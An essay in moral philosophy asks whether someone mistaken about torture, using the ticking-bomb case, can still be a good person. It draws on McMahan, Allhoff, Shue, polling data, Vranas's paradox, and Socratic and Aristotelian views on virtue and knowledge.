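# Whether a Good Person Can Be Wrong About a Moral Question Such as Torture

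## What it means to be wrong about torture

Moral philosophers usually distinguish judging what people do from judging what people are like, but in ordinary life people mix the two. Someone who learns that a neighbour approves of torture, or would forbid it even to save a city, may conclude that the neighbour is not a good person. Whether that conclusion follows depends on how moral opinions bear on character and blame, and philosophers disagree about this, as they do about torture.

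Suppose two friends, Ruth and Martin, agree on nearly every moral question. Both think it wrong to cheat a stranger, and both would condemn a police force that beat confessions out of suspects. Then they discuss a captive who has hidden a bomb in a city and refuses to reveal where. Ruth thinks officers may torture him if nothing else will find the bomb in time. Martin thinks they may not, however many people die. Neither has ever hurt a prisoner or is likely to be in a position to. If questions like this have right answers, one of them is mistaken.

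### Act, verdict and person

We can judge three things here: the act, the verdict and the person who holds it. The act, an officer torturing the captive, may be permissible, required or wrong. The verdict, Ruth's or Martin's judgement about acts of that kind, may be correct or mistaken and may rest on good or bad reasons. The person may be good, bad or, like most people, somewhere in between.

A person's acts may not match their verdict. An officer who believes that torture is always wrong may still torture under pressure. If Martin is right, that officer does wrong despite holding the correct verdict, while Ruth is mistaken but has not acted on her view. *Torture and Ticking Bombs* (Hall, 2022) recounts a case in which the philosopher Michael Walzer recommends such a mismatch. A newly elected politician must decide whether to order the torture of a rebel leader who knows where several bombs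 are. Walzer holds that the politician should give the order while still believing that torture is always wrong. Philosophers call this the problem of dirty hands.

A person can also do something wrong without being blameworthy or bad. A nurse who injects a patient from a vial that the manufacturer mislabelled does the wrong thing, but she deserves no blame if she could not have known. McMahan (2008) describes a parallel case in *Torture in Principle and in Practice*. Interrogators have strong evidence that an attack is coming and that their captive knows about it, but he is not a terrorist and knows nothing. McMahan calls torturing him objectively wrong, because no good could come of it, but possibly "subjectively permissible", because it would have been permissible if the interrogators' reasonable beliefs had been true. Martin would reject that excuse, since he thinks the act would be wrong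 even if those beliefs were true.

Deserving blame for an act does not by itself make someone a bad person. A tired man who humiliates his teenage son in front of guests deserves blame for it but may still be a good man. Conversely, someone who would enjoy torturing people but never gets the opportunity may be a bad person even if they have never done anything wrong.

Even if Ruth is wrong about the captive, it takes more to show that she is to blame for her opinion, and still more to show that she is a bad person. "Not a good person" is a milder charge than "a bad person", though people who are angry about torture tend to move from the first to the second. Some philosophers would object before this point, because they think a good person would not even consider torture.

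### The legal definition and the legal ban

The standard legal definition comes from the United Nations' *Convention against Torture* (1984). Under Article 1, an act is torture if it meets four conditions:

- it causes severe pain or suffering, whether physical or mental;
- the person who causes the pain does so intentionally;
- the purpose is to obtain information or a confession, to punish, to intimidate or coerce, or something similar, or the reason is some form of discrimination;
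- a public official inflicts the pain, instigates it, or consents or acquiesces in it.

Under the UN Convention against Torture, which came into force in 1987, pain that comes only from lawful sanctions is not torture. Under Article 2, "no exceptional circumstances whatsoever" can justify torture, whether war, the threat of war, political instability or any other public emergency. An order from a superior cannot justify it either.

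The definition is narrower than everyday usage, since it excludes a kidnapper who burns his victim with cigarettes unless an official is involved. The word "severe" also makes it vague. McMahan argues that this vagueness is a problem for absolutists, who hold that torture is wrong in every possible circumstance. They must explain why pain just above the threshold could never be justified when slightly less severe pain sometimes could.

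The political theorist Jamie Mayerfeld traces the ban's wording to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948, where the prohibition is a moral demand that precedes any law and rests on the equal dignity of all human beings. But a state can have good reason to ban something outright even if it would be morally permissible on rare occasions, so a person can support Article 2 without being an absolutist.

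### The main verdicts

Absolutists include the lawyer Ben Juratowitch, whose essay McMahan was replying to, and the legal scholar Kim Lane Scheppele, who affirms the absolute view on grounds of human dignity but argues mainly from torture's practical effects. McMahan observes that most people who call torture absolutely wrong do not think the same of killing. They therefore need to explain what makes torture different. David Sussman, who himself reserves judgement on absolutism, offers the explanation that torture turns the victim's own will against him and makes him an accomplice in his own violation, which killing in war or self-defence need not do. McMahan answers that a bomber can escape this by revealing where the bomb is, which he ought to do anyway.

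The usual argument against absolutism is the ticking-bomb case, which divides Ruth and Martin. *A Defense of Torture* (Allhoff, 2005) states it with unusual care. The authorities are certain that their captive is responsible for the bomb and knows how to defuse it. They have no other way to stop it, and with his information they are sure to succeed. He will not talk without torture, and under torture he will give only the true details. Allhoff thinks that nearly everyone will accept torture here. He argues that almost every major moral theory can permit it too, including utilitarianism, which tells people to maximise total happiness, and most theories built on rights and duties. The exception is Immanuel Kant's ethics, which he rejects partly for that reason. He holds that torture is morally required in some cases.

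Critics often reply that no real case meets these conditions. Allhoff answers that the conditions are jointly sufficient for torture to be permissible, and he does not claim that they are necessary. His argument therefore leaves open whether torture is permissible in real cases that don't meet all of them, though he expects the theories that survive it to justify some real torture as well. Uwe Steinhoff (2006), in *Torture*, goes further and defends torture in less spectacular bomb cases and in "Dirty Harry" cases, named after a film in which a detective tortures a kidnapper to find his victim.

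McMahan agrees with Allhoff about the imagined case but gives a different reason. Defenders of torture usually describe it as the lesser evil. That reasoning does not distinguish between the terrorist and his small child, and it might favour torturing the child in front of him if that would break him sooner, with less suffering overall. McMahan finds this clearly wrong and instead justifies torturing the terrorist on the grounds of liability. He argues that someone must suffer because the terrorist planted the bomb and refuses to help, so it is just that the terrorist be the one. Torturing him would not violate his rights, but the child has done nothing to forfeit any rights.

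McMahan still argues that the law should forbid torture absolutely. Officials who contemplate torture are judges in their own cause. Those with unjust aims would exploit any legal permission, and those with just aims would stretch it. States would shield their torturers, so nobody could enforce the conditions on that permission. McMahan knows of no actual case of torture that met the high threshold for a lesser-evil justification. He thinks a world without torture whose inhabitants held "mistaken absolutist beliefs" would be better than a world that accepted his own view and went on torturing. He doubts that anyone faces that choice, but the comparison shows that a correct moral view does not guarantee good results.

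In *Torture in Dreamland*, Henry Shue (2006) argues against using the ticking bomb example to guide real decisions. As Hall explains the objection, the example misleads in two ways. It idealises by adding convenient features, so that the authorities hold the right man, torture quickly produces the truth, and the torture happens only once. It also abstracts, meaning it leaves out inconvenient features, above all the institution that competent torture would need. Somebody must train and supervise the torturers, and a state that keeps such a staff has made torture a standing practice. When the captive turns out to know nothing, the same officials will be tempted to move on to the next suspect.

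Shue's objection and Allhoff's argument are easier to reconcile than their tone suggests. A reader can grant that torture would be permissible under Allhoff's stipulations and also agree with Shue that those stipulations hide nearly everything that matters to a government. Shue's objection does rule out moving quickly from the stipulated case to a conclusion about what a government may do.

### Four things to be wrong about

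Torrente (2015), in *Toward a Political Ethics of Torture*, holds that "is torture morally permissible?" is a cluster of questions about what torture is, what the facts are and how to reason in ethics. He concludes that scholars with opposite verdicts "are not really for or against the same thing at all". That goes too far, because Allhoff and an absolutist do contradict each other about the case of the captive and the bomb. But Torrente is right that the question contains several disagreements, four of which matter for judging a person.

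A person can be wrong about torture in an imagined case, such as the ticking bomb. Because the facts of that case are stipulated, any mistake about it is a moral one. A person can also be wrong about policy, even after judging the imagined case correctly. If McMahan is right, someone who argues from the ticking bomb to a law permitting torture makes this second kind of mistake.

A person can also be wrong about the facts, chiefly about whether torture works. Hall cites the neuroscientist Shane O'Mara, who argues that severe pain and the stress that comes with it impair a captive's ability to give accurate information. O'Mara also argues that probably no technique would make a well-prepared captive talk quickly, before shock or dissociation set in. A supporter of torture who has never heard this is factually ignorant, and might share every moral principle with an opponent who has.

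The remaining disagreement is about particular uses of torture. Torrente remarks that officials responsible for torture rarely consider themselves torturers. Such an official may sincerely condemn torture in general but fail to recognize a particular case of it.

Ruth's opinion about the captive is only about the imagined case. A listener who takes it as support for a government's interrogation programme is attributing views to her about policy, effectiveness and actual prisoners that she has not expressed.

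The mistake could also be Martin's. If torture is ever permissible, his absolutism is false. How much this matters depends on whether torture would be merely permissible or, as Allhoff holds of some cases, required. If it is merely permissible, an official who shared Martin's view and refused to torture would do nothing wrong, despite having a false belief about the alternative. If it is required, the same refusal would be a grave wrong, and people would die because the official mistook a moral error for integrity. If absolutism is true, Ruth is mistaken, and an official who acted on her view and tortured someone would commit one of the worst wrongs there are.

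### How common each verdict is

*U.S. Public Opinion on Torture, 2001–2009*, by Gronke, Rejali and colleagues, is the fullest record of American opinion in the years after the September 2001 attacks. It collects 32 polls covering about 30,000 people. On average 55% opposed torture and 40.8% favoured it, and supporters did not form a majority until June 2009. The pollsters generally described a suspect who might know of a coming attack, and they asked or implied that torture would yield accurate information, so respondents were answering something close to the ticking-bomb question. Wording still made a difference. In 2009 Gallup found 55% in favour of "harsh interrogation" techniques, while other polls that named waterboarding found wide majorities against it.

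Pollsters commonly count people who think torture is rarely justified as opponents, although these people do not rule it out. In the survey that Gronke and colleagues commissioned in 2008, 15% thought torture was often justified, 30% sometimes and 29% never, which leaves about a quarter for "rarely". The respondents also misjudged one another's views. Those who answered "often" believed that more than a third of the country agreed with them.

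American opinion then moved towards acceptance. The Pew Research Center found that in 2004, 53% said torture could "rarely" or "never" be justified, but in 2011, 53% said it could "often" or "sometimes" be justified. In a March 2016 Reuters/Ipsos poll reported by TIME, 63% said "often" or "sometimes" and 15% said "never". In Britain, by contrast, YouGov's *People in Britain divided over use of torture* reported in December 2014 that half thought no circumstances could justify torture by their own security services.

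The best international figures come from a 2016 survey by the International Committee of the Red Cross of more than 17,000 people, most of them in countries at war. VOA Learning English reported that 36% accepted torturing a captured enemy combatant to get important military information, up from 28% in 1999, and that the share who called it wrong had fallen from 66% to 48%. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why are Americans more tolerant of torture than other nations?* reported that 46% of Americans in the survey accepted it.

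In 2019 the ICRC surveyed more than 16,000 millennials in 16 countries and territories. The polling firm's summary, Ipsos' *Millennials are against use of nuclear weapons in any circumstances*, reports that 55% thought torturing an enemy combatant was never acceptable. The figure was 71% in Syria and Colombia, 29% in Nigeria and 23% in Israel. The Australian Red Cross' *Young people think a major war is likely in their lifetime* reports that 41% in the same survey found torture acceptable in some circumstances.

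These numbers cast doubt on Allhoff's expectation that nearly everyone will accept torture in the ticking-bomb case, although no pollster offered respondents the certainty that he stipulates. If absolutism is true, about two in five of the young people in the 2019 survey were wrong about torture, and so were most Americans in 2016. If absolutism is false, more than half of those young people were wrong. If that mistake were enough to make someone bad, a large share of humanity would be bad whichever side is right, whatever their motives and however they treat the people around them. Someone could accept that result, since good people may not be common. But anyone who condemns Ruth for her verdict alone must also condemn the many people who share it and, if Martin is the one who is mistaken, must by the same rule condemn him and everyone who agrees with him.

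## How one fault counts in judging a whole person

Suppose Ruth's verdict about the captive is a moral fault, but she is otherwise honest, kind and fair. A critic who concludes that she is not a good person needs some way of combining the fault with everything else about her, and critics seldom say what it is. Two people can agree on every fact about Ruth and still disagree about whether she is a good person, because they combine the facts differently or mean different things by "a good person".

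### Ideal, threshold and comparison

On the strictest view, a good person has no moral faults. According to legend, the Greek philosopher Diogenes walked around Athens in daylight with a lamp, looking for an honest man. In *The Demandingness of Virtue*, Siscoe (2020) argues that Diogenes understood the word correctly. Some adjectives, such as "long", have a standard that shifts with the context. If one of two short pipes is clearly longer, a listener can point to "the long one". But if both pipes are bent, asking for "the straight one" makes no sense, even when one is less bent. Siscoe holds that "honest", "just" and "virtuous" behave like "straight". If Mark has told four white lies this week and Susan two, it is odd to ask which is the honest one, but the question is natural if Susan has told none. On this view, only a perfectly honest person is strictly honest, and calling a friend who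 falls short of that "honest" is useful but false, like calling a rough line straight.

"Good" seems to work more like "long". People readily call the more decent of two brothers "the good brother", even when both have plenty of faults. The ideal reading would also make the charge against Ruth trivially true. Neither she, Martin, nor any of their critics would be a good person, and nobody would need to hear her opinion of torture to know that she wasn't.

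An ideal may still be useful as a guide. Daniel Russell (2016), in *Putting Ideals in Their Place*, argues that people who want to improve need a model free of their own shortcomings, since otherwise they could not tell which changes are improvements. In his view, an ideal shows only which direction is better. Curzer (2015), in *Against Idealization in Virtue Ethics*, denies that we need ideals even for that. We can call one chair good, or better than another, without knowing whether the ideal chair has arms. We can rank investments by profit and risk, or cooks by how closely their food resembles our mother's. Russell could reply that anyone who knows what would improve a chair already has part of an ideal in mind. But both philosophers agree that a person can fall short of perfection and still have real virtues, which is what matters for Ruth.

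Russell and Curzer both accept a threshold above which a person is good enough to count as good. Christine Swanton likewise defines a virtue as a disposition to respond to things "in an excellent or good enough way". According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, her reason is that morality has to leave room for self-love and human frailty. Curzer sets separate thresholds for how a person sees, feels, wants, chooses and acts, and allows that someone who acts wrongly on very rare occasions is still virtuous. None of these philosophers offers a precise cut-off. An article for engineers in Structure magazine describes Russell's version as a "vague satis concept" (satis is Latin for "enough"), meaning that there are clear cases on either side but no definite boundary between them.

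Swanton lets the threshold vary with circumstances, which matters for people whose whole society shares a moral mistake. Siscoe cites Julia Annas, who argues that the Roman Stoics were not fully virtuous because they tolerated slavery. On Swanton's view, a Stoic might still have met the threshold for someone in Rome. Annas also thinks that people who fall short of full virtue can be brave, loyal or generous.

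In one sense, a good person is someone who is better than most people. This is the most lenient standard for a common mistake. In 2016, when most Americans accepted torture, an American who agreed with them was no worse in that respect than the majority. In a country where nearly everyone rejected torture, the same opinion would count heavily against the person who held it. It would be strange if Ruth could become a good person by moving abroad, so people probably mean more than this comparison when they call someone good.

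Curzer warns against judging one person by an ideal standard and another by a realistic one, which can make the worse of the two look better. People arguing about torture are prone to this. Martin's friends can excuse his faults as only human while demanding perfection of Ruth, and Ruth's friends can do the reverse.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose we could score people from 0 to 10 in ten areas of moral life, and that an overall score of 6 counts as good. The numbers are invented, and nobody knows how to measure such things. Clare scores 8 in nine areas, including honesty, patience and care for her family, but 2 in the tenth, her treatment of people she regards as enemies. Owen scores 6 in everything.

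| Rule | Clare | Owen |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | (9 × 8 + 2) / 10 = 7.4, good | 6.0, good |
| Tenth area weighs five times as much | (9 × 8 + 5 × 2) / 14 = 5.9, not good | 6.0, good |
| Any score below 4 disqualifies | not good, whatever the average | good |

Clare's friends and critics may know the same facts about her and agree that she deserves a 2 in the tenth area. If her friends take a plain average and her critics give the tenth area extra weight, more examples of her patience or her cruelty will not settle their argument. Clare drops below 6 once the tenth area weighs more than four and a half times as much as each of the others, so the argument may depend on whether the right weight is four or five. Much disagreement about people like Clare is of this kind, and the only way to make progress is to ask what could justify each rule.

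A plain average makes sense if the aim is to take everything about Clare into account without favouring any of it. But enough merit elsewhere can then make up for any fault. Vranas (2004), in *The Indeterminacy Paradox*, objects that someone disposed to commit brutal murders could then still count as good.

Unequal weights avoid some of this, but they need a basis. We could weight an area by how much other people stand to lose, or by how often it comes up in the person's life. Torture would get a heavy weight on the first measure because it harms its victims so severely, but a light one on the second because nearly everyone goes through life without ever deciding whether to torture someone.

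The argument for a disqualifying score is that the people Clare mistreats gain nothing from her patience with her children. British driving examiners use a similar rule, failing a candidate for one dangerous fault however good the rest of the drive was. The drawback is that Owen counts as good and Clare does not, though he is worse than she is in nine areas out of ten. The rule is also easier to defend when it is applied to how Clare treats people than to her opinion about an imagined case, which has no victims.

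All three rules treat the ten scores as independent, but the scores may not be. Russell points out that giving away other people's property is not generosity, and Aristotle held that nobody can fully have one virtue without the rest. If Clare's kindness does not extend to her enemies, perhaps she never deserved an 8 for kindness.

Ruth's case differs from Clare's, even if Ruth is wrong about the captive. Her verdict would be one item within an area such as concern for people in the state's power, which also includes her condemnation of police who beat suspects. The verdict might lower her score in that area from 8 to 7, or to 5, but it alone would not lower it to 2.

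### Vranas's paradox

Vranas thinks that for most people no overall answer exists. His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Most people are fragmented: they behave, or would behave, deplorably in many varied situations and admirably in many others.
2. A fragmented person is neither good, nor bad, nor in between.
3. So most people are neither good, nor bad, nor in between. Vranas calls them "indeterminate".

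By "deplorable" he means seriously blameworthy, and by "admirable" highly praiseworthy.

Vranas's main evidence of deplorable behaviour comes from Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the early 1960s. The experimenter told volunteers to give a man increasingly strong electric shocks whenever he answered a question wrongly. The man was an accomplice and received no shocks, but the volunteers heard him scream and demand his release. Of the 40 volunteers, 80% went at least halfway up the scale and 65% to the top, 450 volts. Since about 80% of participants reported believing that the shocks were real, Vranas estimates that 64% behaved deplorably. He also cites Philip Zimbardo's mock prison at Stanford in 1971, where students playing guards humiliated students playing prisoners and every guard was abusive at some point.

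The evidence of admirable behaviour comes from staged emergencies. Around 1972, researchers at Florida State University had a technician pretend to be electrocuted as a student walked past. All but one of the students helped, and about 71% of the helpers pulled him clear of the equipment, at apparent risk to their own lives. In another experiment, a woman on a beach or in a New York restaurant asked a stranger to watch her belongings, and an accomplice then stole them. All 18 strangers ran after the thief and stopped him. When the victim had only asked for a light, 5 of 44 strangers did so.

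Some of these studies have held up better than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016, revised 2023) reports serious concerns about the prison experiment and calls to remove it from textbooks. Milgram's finding is better supported. Vranas lists high rates of obedience in eight countries besides the United States, though some philosophers doubt that the experiment reveals much about compassion. The electrocution study tested only male students at one university. The encyclopedia also describes a 2019 study by Philpot and colleagues of 219 camera recordings of public aggression in three countries. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of them, but on average fewer than four of the roughly 16 bystanders present did. The study therefore gives weaker support to Vranas's admirable majority than the 90.9% figure suggests.

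Vranas calculates from such figures that at least 71% of people are fragmented. He averages Milgram's 64% with 100% for the guards in the prison experiment, which gives 82% behaving deplorably in a typical situation of this sort. He then supposes that people prone to such behaviour show it in 91% of these situations, so at least 82/91 of the population, or about 90%, must be prone to it. The same steps give 81% who are prone to admirable behaviour. Since 90 and 81 total 171, at least 71% of people must belong to both groups. The figure of 91% is only a midpoint between 82% and 100%. Without the prison experiment, the same method gives about 59%, which is still a majority. A more serious weakness is that Vranas extends the results of a few experiments to an indefinitely long list of situations that nobody has tested.

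He supports the second premise with a comparison and a proof. A lake with many hot areas and many cold ones is not lukewarm, and in the same way a fragmented person is not in between good and bad. The proof assumes that if each of two people behaves much better than the other in many situations, neither is the better person overall. For any fragmented person, we can imagine a bad person who behaves deplorably wherever the fragmented one behaves admirably, and neutrally everywhere else. Each behaves much better than the other in many situations, so the fragmented person is not better overall. But anyone good or in between would be better than every bad person, so the fragmented person is neither good nor in between. A similar comparison with a good person shows that the fragmented person is not bad.

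The assumption behind the proof leads to a conclusion that is hard to accept. Vranas imagines a dictator, "Schitler", who has several million people murdered but also behaves admirably in many varied situations. By Vranas's reasoning, Schitler is not bad, and is no worse than someone who never does anything notable. Vranas admits that it is counterintuitive to deny that Schitler is bad, but he thinks the alternatives are worse.

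Vranas considers three replies to the paradox, one of which is that behaviour in strange experiments has no bearing on character. He answers that behaviour counts according to how serious it is, however unusual the setting. He asked 32 psychology students whether it would matter to their view of their best friend that the friend would inexcusably refuse to help them in some very unlikely situation, and 26 said yes. Daniel Russell criticises how philosophers use such experiments for a different reason, arguing that to understand someone's character, we have to know how that person saw the situation. For example, one man who finds a coin on a table leaves it because he thinks taking it would be stealing, while another pockets it as a piece of luck. Russell's argument may defend the idea that people have stable characters, but it does not answer Vranas, since a person can act consistently with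 how they see things and still behave deplorably half the time.

Another reply is to use a different rule for judging people. Averaging would let us rate fragmented people again, and so would what Vranas calls an impurity view, on which deplorable behaviour in many situations makes a person bad whatever else they do. That is harsher than the disqualifying score in Clare's case, which only stopped her from being good. Vranas rejects the impurity view because mildly deplorable behaviour would then outweigh any amount of heroism. For the sake of argument, he grants a weaker version, on which only extremely deplorable behaviour guarantees that a person is bad. This version seems better than the view he prefers. It makes Schitler bad, and since few people resemble him, Vranas can still say that most people are indeterminate.

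His preferred reply is to accept the conclusion and stop judging whole characters. On this view, we should instead make local evaluations, for example that someone is regularly nice to colleagues, without assuming that this will carry over to other settings.

Even on Vranas's strict standard, a person with one fault can still be good. Deplorable behaviour rules out being good only if it occurs in many situations of different kinds, so a failing that appears in only one recurring kind of situation may not be enough. Vranas also counts what people would do in situations they never face. A man who stays out of bars because he knows he would start shooting people, and who avoids other temptations for similar reasons, is not good even if he never harms anyone. So Ruth's verdict could matter to Vranas as a sign of what she would do, but only if she would do it in a wide range of situations and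 without an excuse.

### Mixed characters

The philosopher Christian Miller draws on much of the same psychology but reaches a less drastic conclusion. According to a review of his book *Moral Character* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he holds that most people's characters are neither good enough for virtue nor bad enough for vice. He says these people have "mixed traits." *In Defense of Ordinary Moral Character Judgment* describes these as stable dispositions to act in ways that look virtuous in some situations and vicious in others. Everyday words such as "honest" and "cruel" do not fit these traits.

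Part of Miller's evidence is that people behave less badly than they could. Church Life Journal's *Neither Virtuous nor Vicious* gives two of his examples. Students often cheat, but usually much less than they could get away with. And when Milgram's experimenters put no pressure on volunteers to give shocks, hardly anyone gave severe ones, though a cruel person would not have needed the pressure.

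Wake Forest University, where Miller teaches, quotes him as saying that "most of our friends, colleagues, and even family members are not virtuous people". If he is right, whether Ruth counts as a good person depends heavily on where her critic sets the threshold. If it requires real virtue, most people fail it whatever they think about torture, and we learn almost nothing about Ruth in particular from hearing that she is "not a good person". A lower threshold would include most people with mixed characters, so one more fault in someone who already has the usual ones would often make no difference.

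### Can one fault be enough?

Philosophers have asked whether a single fault, if extreme enough, can make a person evil. In *Consistency of character and the character of evil*, Daniel Haybron distinguishes an extremity view from a consistency view. On an extremity view, a person is evil if they have one trait, such as cruelty, to a sufficient degree. On a consistency view, evil people are consistently vicious and have no good side. Haybron favours the consistency view, which explains why "evil" sounds so final but awkwardly implies that a mass murderer with some real virtue, such as loyalty to his friends, is not evil. An extremity view avoids this problem, and its conclusion about Schitler is also more natural.

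It also seems that a person can be evil without doing evil often. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of Evil* describes an example from Luke Russell (not Daniel Russell) in which a brooding killer plans and fantasises about an attack for a long time, then commits all her murders at once. Luke Russell thinks she can be an evil person although she rarely does evil, so he rejects theories on which evil people must do evil regularly. Defenders of those theories can answer that she regularly had evil feelings and desires, but that answer locates the evil in what she feels and wants rather than in what she does.

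A sadist who relishes other people's suffering but is too cowardly to hurt anyone may still be evil. But a man who feels pleasure at others' pain against his will, and is horrified by it, deserves pity, so feelings alone are not enough to make someone evil. Todd Calder therefore looks to desires. He argues that regularly wanting others to suffer significant harm for an unworthy goal is enough to make someone evil. A goal is unworthy in this sense if it would be better for nobody to suffer the harm and for the goal to go unachieved.

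By these tests Ruth is not evil, even if absolutism is true. She has a good side, so she is not evil on a consistency view. She takes no pleasure in the captive's pain and wants it only as a means of saving a city, which is hardly an unworthy goal in Calder's sense. Martin, if he is the one who is wrong, does not want anyone to die. But if someone supports torture because he likes to think of captives suffering, his cruelty could be enough to make him evil on an extremity view, even if he had never expressed an opinion about torture.

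## Whether a good person needs moral knowledge

A tradition that began in ancient Athens holds that people are good only if they know what is good. On this view, someone who is wrong about a matter as serious as torture was never really kind or just. A critic who weighs Ruth's verdict against her honesty and kindness assumes instead that her verdict is separate from these virtues.

### Socrates on knowledge

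In Plato's *Protagoras*, the teacher Protagoras thinks that courage, at least, is separate from the other virtues, since a man can be unjust and ignorant but very brave. Socrates argues that courage is a kind of knowledge.

Socrates begins with the common opinion that people often know what is best but fail to do it because pleasure, pain, love or fear overcomes them. For the sake of the argument, he gets his listeners to agree that the good is the same as the pleasant. If so, a man who eats too much because pleasure overcomes him, knowing that it is bad for him, does something bad because the good overcomes him. Socrates finds this ridiculous and argues that the man must have misjudged the amounts of pleasure and pain. A pleasure close at hand looks bigger than a distant pain, just as near objects look bigger than far ones, and the man lacked the "art of measurement" needed to compare them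 correctly. Socrates concludes that nobody willingly goes after what they believe to be bad. He also argues that cowards do not know what they should fear, and that courage is this knowledge. Protagoras nods very reluctantly at the claim about cowards and stays silent at the one about courage.

If Socrates is right, whichever of Ruth and Martin is mistaken about the captive lacks some virtue simply by being mistaken. But his argument depends on equating the good with the pleasant, and the pleasures and pains in his examples are mostly the agent's own, whereas an interrogator has to weigh other people's. Socrates must also say that the officer who believes torture is wrong, but tortures under pressure, did not really know it was wrong. Epoché Magazine's *On the Relation Between Virtue and Knowledge* (2025) explains that Aristotle rejected this view because we plainly see people act against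 their better judgement. It also describes a common objection that if all wrongdoing comes from ignorance, and ignorance reduces blame, it is hard to see how anyone could deserve much blame for anything. A critic of Ruth who followed Socrates would have more reason to teach her than to condemn her.

### Aristotle on ignorance

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle avoids this problem by treating some ignorance as an excuse and some as a fault. He thinks people deserve pity and pardon when they are ignorant of the particulars of an act, such as whom they are acting on or what instrument they are using. The nurse with the mislabelled vial is ignorant in this way. But he says we blame people for ignorance of "the universal", which here includes what one ought to do. He writes that every wicked man is ignorant of this, and that errors of this kind make people unjust and generally bad.

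Even if every wicked person is ignorant of what they ought to do, as Aristotle says in this passage, a person with a mistaken moral belief need not be wicked. If Ruth is wrong, Aristotle gives her critic a reason to blame her, but the critic needs a further argument to show that she is a bad person.

The line between the two kinds of ignorance is also unclear, which matters for torture. Some people support torture because they believe it makes captives tell the truth quickly. That belief is general, but it is factual rather than moral. When Aristotle later discusses errors in deliberation, his example of a mistake about the universal is failing to know that all heavy water is bad, which is a general fact about health. If he means the same thing by "universal" in both places, he might blame someone for being wrong about whether torture works, even though that is a factual mistake.

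In Book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle also argues that full virtue and practical wisdom require each other. Children and animals can be brave or gentle by nature, but he thinks these natural virtues can do harm without understanding, just as a strong body moving without sight can fall heavily. Only practical wisdom turns them into virtues in the strict sense. Practical wisdom also requires virtue. A clever person can achieve good or bad aims, but only a good person sees which aims are right, because wickedness distorts our view of them. Since practical wisdom is one thing, Aristotle concludes that whoever has it has all the virtues.

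### The argument from the unity of the virtues

Philosophers call this last claim the unity of the virtues. Bailey (2010), in *What Knowledge is Necessary for Virtue?*, sets out a modern argument for it by John McDowell. The first four steps below follow McDowell, and the last four apply his conclusion to torture.

1. A full virtue never leads the person who has it to act wrongly.
2. A situation that calls for one virtue may also call for any of the others.
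3. Virtues are stable, so a person has one only if they would also get things right in situations they have not met.
4. So nobody fully has one virtue without the practical wisdom to see what all the virtues require.
5. Someone who is wrong about torture misjudges what justice or compassion requires.
6. So that person lacks practical wisdom, and therefore lacks every full virtue.
7. A good person has full virtue.
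8. So someone who is wrong about torture is not a good person.

The first few steps rest on the idea that virtues often depend on one another. The blogger drmaciver (2021), in *What's up with the unity of the virtues?*, quotes an example from Julia Annas. If a man feels for victims but lacks the courage to stand up to a bully, his compassion is flawed too, because victims cannot rely on it. The stability requirement is why it would not help Ruth to point out that she will never interrogate anyone. In Bailey's example, a commander can act bravely in a battle where generosity is irrelevant, but he has the virtue of courage only if he would have known what to do had generosity mattered.

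The argument counts just as much against Martin. If Allhoff is right that torture is sometimes required, Martin misjudges what justice or compassion requires for the people in the city. The argument also leads to harsh judgements of people we admire. Bailey mentions that Gandhi seems to have controlled his sons' lives too much, which would mean that he did not fully have even the fortitude he is famous for.

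Gary Watson objects that the premises don't support so strong a conclusion. As Bailey explains the objection, a generous person needs to understand justice when generosity and justice both matter, but can be wrong about justice where generosity is irrelevant and still be generous. Suppose a court asks an officer whether she tortured a prisoner. Honesty requires her to know that she should tell the truth, but not whether the torture was permissible. Ruth could therefore be honest even if she is mistaken about the captive. It would be harder to argue that she is still just or compassionate, because his case requires both virtues. Bailey accepts Watson's point but thinks it changes little, because so many situations require several virtues at once that anyone who never went wrong about one of them would already be close to having them all.

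Wolf (2007), in *Moral Psychology and the Unity of the Virtues*, defends a qualified version of the thesis. She argues that virtue essentially involves knowing what matters, and that this knowledge is holistic, so nobody can have one part of it perfectly without the rest. To have one virtue perfectly, a person therefore needs the knowledge that the other virtues require. This is weaker than Aristotle's claim, since someone could know what courage requires and still be too afraid to do it. Ruth and Martin both know that the captive's agony and the lives in the city matter, but they disagree about whether the lives can ever justify the agony. On Wolf's view, whichever of them is wrong has no virtue perfectly, but could still have much of the knowledge that virtue requires.

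### Can good people's virtues lead them astray?

Many people would naturally call a Nazi brave if he faces danger calmly for his cause. If they are right, a virtue can lead to wrong action, and the unity argument fails at its first step. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski compares him to a cellist who sounds worse when she starts learning the proper technique, but is closer to playing well than someone who keeps to the old method. In the same way, the Nazi would be better than a well-meaning coward if someone could redirect his bravery to a good cause. Bailey replies that this shows only that the trait could become a virtue. She wants to reserve the word "virtue" for people who get things right, though she admits that she has no conclusive argument for this.

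Sreenivasan (2009), in *Disunity of Virtue*, makes an objection that does not depend on villains. He argues that the first premise assumes that a set of virtues could protect someone completely from moral error. He thinks none can, partly because there are moral considerations that no virtue characteristically makes people sensitive to. Liability in McMahan's sense may be one. Whether a man who plants a bomb forfeits his right not to be tortured is a difficult question in the theory of rights, and a very fair and compassionate person could get it wrong. If knowing who has forfeited which rights is part of justice, as a defender of unity might say, then nobody could be fully just without a correct theory of rights, and philosophers who have spent years on the subject still disagree about it.

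In *Moral Incompetence*, Morton (2006) describes people who mean well and have the usual virtues but handle moral problems badly. In one example, a professor has to tell a graduate student that he has passed an exam but that the examiners doubt he is suited to research. It is right to tell him, and she means to do it kindly. But she tells him bluntly, sees his distress, praises his intelligence, suggests law school and then leaves to teach a class. The student falls into a dangerous depression. Things like this keep happening, and she never finds out because she is too confident in her good intentions to notice the results.

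Morton does not think the professor is unkind, unjust or a bad person, although she may do more damage than someone who is slightly unkind. He suggests that moral problems require a particular combination of abilities, such as imagining how others feel, predicting consequences and balancing principles against special circumstances. He compares this to riding a unicycle, which some people with good balance and coordination still cannot manage. We would want to advise the professor privately, not condemn her. Aristotle could reply that if she lacks practical wisdom, she also lacks full kindness. Even so, Morton would be right that she needs advice more than different aims in life.

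If Ruth is the one who is wrong, she is wrong about what anyone may do to a captive. The professor's mistake is different, because she has the right aim but fails to achieve it. But Morton thinks that philosophers' puzzles, such as those about harming some people to save others, also show how hard moral problems can be, and the ticking-bomb case is a puzzle of this kind.

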